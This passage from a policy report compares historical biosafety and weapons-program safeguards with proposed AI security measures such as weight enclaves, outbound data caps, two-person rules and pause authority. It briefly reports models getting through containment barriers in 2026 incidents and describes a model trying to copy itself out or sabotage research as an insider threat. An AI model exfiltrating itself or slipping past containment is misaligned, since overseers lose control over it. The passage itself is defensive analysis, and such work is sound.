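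A careful inventory would at least help a laboratory notice a theft. Before 2001, American laboratories were not required to keep a central database of dangerous agents. In early 2009, a USAMRIID researcher found four vials that were not listed in the institute's database, and a full count turned up 9,079 unlisted vials, 141 of them containing regulated agents. Departing scientists had left many of them in freezers. There is no sign that anyone stole material, but with so many unlisted vials, the institute probably would not have noticed a theft.

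Compartmentalization slowed leaks, since most of Biopreparat's staff knew too little to reveal the whole program. It didn't work on Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, whose jobs required them to know a great deal. Its effect also can't be separated from that of fear, since Soviet scientists risked far more by talking than American ones did.

Inspectors do well when they know what to look for. They could check every declared ton of chemical weapons, but in Iraq they learned of the filled bombs and warheads only after Hussein Kamel defected. Ordinary laboratories can also escape scrutiny. According to Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007), Edward Hammond, who ran a private watchdog called the Sunshine Project, was the first to reveal the infections that Texas A&M had failed to report.

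People report accidents honestly only if they don't fear the consequences. Fort Detrick's official policy was to encourage reports and never punish people for making them. In practice, Vogel writes, the safety staff changed their procedures twice in the late 1950s, probably because intrusive investigations had led workers to hide mistakes. In a 1959 survey, only 49 percent of laboratory workers said their supervisor always encouraged them to report minor accidents. Better reporting also makes a laboratory look worse, so some of the infections Fort Detrick recorded in the 1950s may reflect better detection.

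| Safeguard | Where it worked | Where it failed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective clothing and training | Skin anthrax at Fort Detrick | Inhaled anthrax, 1951 | Fairly strong |
| Vaccinating staff | Tularemia and Q fever | Early tularemia and brucellosis vaccines | Strong |
| Exhaust filters and maintenance | No known infection in Frederick | Sverdlovsk | Strong for the failure, weak for the success |
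| Remote sites | Probably reduced casualties | Aralsk, the *Carella*, Dugway | Moderate |
| Vaccination and quarantine after a release | Aralsk | Too late for many at Sverdlovsk | Strong for smallpox |
| Vetting | Unknown | Fuchs, Hall, Pasechnik, probably Ivins | Weak |
| Compartmentalization | Biopreparat, for about 15 years | Pasechnik, Alibek | Moderate |
| Inspections | Declared chemical stockpiles | Iraq until 1995, Texas A&M | Strong for declared stocks, weak for hidden ones |
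| Reporting without punishment | Partly, at Fort Detrick | Reluctant supervisors there | Weak |

### What secrecy did to safety

Secrecy sometimes made programs safer. During the Second World War, the leaders of what was then Camp Detrick feared that an outbreak in Frederick "would be disastrous because of the resultant publicity". Vogel argues that the showers, disposable clothing and waste incinerators protected the program's secrecy as much as they protected the town. The safety staff put more effort into keeping microbes on the base than into protecting the people who handled them, and they were more successful at containment.

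The same concern led the army to control its workers' medical care. Detrick's researchers could not donate blood, because an enemy might have learned from unusual antibodies what the camp was studying. They had to clear any outside treatment with the camp's doctors. They were supposed to sign a paper letting the military bury them in secret if a biological agent killed them. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist there, recalled receiving this paper when he was in the hospital with psittacosis, a lung disease he had caught at work.

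Secrecy delayed treatment for the sailors at Bari, and perhaps for the sheep near Dugway. In 1959, Fort Detrick's managers were legally required to report a worker's plague infection to the World Health Organization, but they waited because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting the United States. The records list no other plague case there in that decade, so the delay apparently did no medical harm.

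Concealment can delay treatment even when no official orders it. In 2000 a USAMRIID scientist who had handled glanders bacteria without gloves fell ill and did not tell his civilian doctors what his work involved. They had little reason to suspect glanders, which no American was known to have caught since 1945, and the diagnosis came late. In a fully secret laboratory, a patient might be forbidden to tell doctors about the work.

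A secret program can still share what it learns about safety. Wedum's team published its research on laboratory accidents in open scientific journals, made training films with civilian agencies, and in the 1950s began holding safety conferences with other laboratories. Modern biosafety grew partly out of this work. After Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the Soviet government published a false account of tainted meat in its journals, so foreign doctors did not learn about the filter from them.

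The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that a state project could lose a lot by hiding its accidents. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's announcement, and might not have looked if OpenAI's tests had been a state secret. A government could keep its models and methods secret and still tell other developers how a test went wrong, as Fort Detrick did with its accidents.

### Protecting the weights

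*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the first detailed attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements. It is a draft by a nonprofit task force of engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-center operators. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force also plans to build working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

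The draft's central idea is to keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the project has tested and approved. Researchers may not write and run code interactively in an enclave. They do most of their work on the wider internal network, which has looser rules, and send requests to the model.

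Limiting the number of copies and of people with access has the best historical support of any AI safeguard. Both known leaks of secret weights came from copies that developers had given to outsiders. Developers that do not share their best weights have had no known leaks of them, though their record is short. The USAMRIID freezers show a similar problem, because untracked copies can go missing unnoticed.

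An enclave also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, since an intruder might alter a limit set in software. If a model's weights take up 5 terabytes and the enclave can send out 100 kilobytes a second, copying all of them out would take about 19 months, even if nobody noticed. A thief who shrank the file to a quarter of its size by rounding the weights would need about five months. At 100 kilobytes a second, the connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, so researchers could still use the model heavily.

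The cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything else that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It does nothing to protect algorithmic insights, some of which fit in a few lines of code. No weapons program had a comparable safeguard, since a spy could memorize a bomb design. The case for the cap rests on arithmetic and on the judgment that engineers can build one nobody can bypass.

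The case for protected chips also rests on expert judgment. A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so the draft requires chips that decrypt them only internally, block access from the rest of the computer, refuse unapproved code and resist physical tampering. A thief who copied the encrypted file would then be unable to run it without the keys. The encryption would limit the damage after another barrier had failed, much as vaccination did for the researcher at the leaking cabinet. Today's chips don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

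The draft requires two authorized staff to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area, and two to approve any critical operation on the weights. Vendors must be escorted at all times. USAMRIID now has a similar two-person rule for moving dangerous agents between laboratories. Such a rule is directly relevant to the anthrax letters, because part of the FBI's case against Ivins was that he had worked unexplained late nights in the laboratory. We can only guess whether it would have stopped him, but he would have had to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

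Vendor controls are relevant to a recent case in which a group used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, apparently with help from a contractor's employee. The draft's rule on escorts would not have prevented this, because the group did not need to enter a building. Cutting the network off from outsiders would have, but it would also have ruled out outside users. The draft also calls for an inventory of all suppliers, tests on a sample of chips before the project accepts them, and two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites. If one device has a flaw, the other still protects the link, whereas Sverdlovsk had only one filter.

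The project would also need protection from its own models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a new kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it for a later draft. A building with no outside connection would make it harder to repeat the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents, although OpenAI's models got through a barrier that was not misconfigured.

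### Reporting channels and the power to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests how a centralized American project could make sure bad news reaches its leaders. Technical teams would report on a regular schedule, such as every three months, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

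For slower disagreements, she proposes a channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. An employee there can file a technical objection, and a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, must review it. In the AI project, a colleague could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies only note the complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse says it is unclear whether American whistleblower law would cover such a channel. She also says that the law for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a risk that nobody fully understands.

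An internal reporting channel would probably have done little to prevent the best-known disclosures from weapons programs. Vil Mirzayanov and Pasechnik objected to the weapons themselves, and a committee inside either program could hardly have satisfied them. A channel would be more useful for practical worries, such as a skipped maintenance step or a badly configured test. But staff have to trust it, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels. Supervisors at Fort Detrick discouraged reports, which suggests that a written promise is not enough.

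She would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately, though keeping it stopped would require increasingly senior approval. She takes the idea from open industries rather than secret programs. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to halt the production line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge the captain. At Sverdlovsk, the authority to stop might not have been enough, because the supervisor who switched on the machines apparently did not know that the filter was missing.

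Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage a disloyal employee could do with the power to pause by requiring a senior official's approval for any pause longer than an hour. She would give the final decision to a board of technical experts with legal authority over the project, and would require more than a simple majority to let a model pass each major stage. Before each vote, the technical team would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was acceptably safe. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses would be necessary.

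| AI safeguard | Nearest precedent | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and fewer people with access | LLaMA and Mistral leaks, Manhattan Project spies | Historical, from a few cases | Slower research |
| Cap on outgoing data | None | Arithmetic and expert judgment | Training across several sites may be impossible |
| Protected chips | None close | Expert judgment | Years of work with manufacturers |
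| Two people present | The anthrax letters | One probable case | More staff, fewer spontaneous experiments |
| Vendor controls | Mythos access | One recent case | Delays, fewer suppliers |
| Incident reporting | Fort Detrick, the 2026 AI incidents | Historical, but hard to measure | Embarrassment, some loss of secrecy |
| Protected channel for staff | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Practice in another industry | Management time |
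| Power to pause training | Toyota, airlines | Practice in other industries | Lost time, risk of sabotage |

### Speed and talent

At Fort Detrick, safety cabinets slowed researchers down, and supervisors resisted rules that took up their time. Security could slow an AI project much more. The draft standard requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap to be physically carried on encrypted disks. Developers who now train a model across several data centers might have to stop, which Thiergart and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. They also concede that the best available methods for screening incoming data for hidden attacks are not good enough against a skilled adversary.

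Staffing may be the harder problem. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, shared other experts' worries about slow clearances, foreign staff and remote sites. She added that strict government-style compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. The draft standard her task force published the next year partly accommodates these objections by applying its strictest rules only around the weights.

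That compromise leaves a gap in vetting, because a private company cannot search government intelligence files. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level, but Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough. A state project would have that help from the start, but also the slow clearances.

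Time is also short. Chipmakers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, and protected buildings take years to plan and construct. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the standard is meant to protect models that can do AI research.
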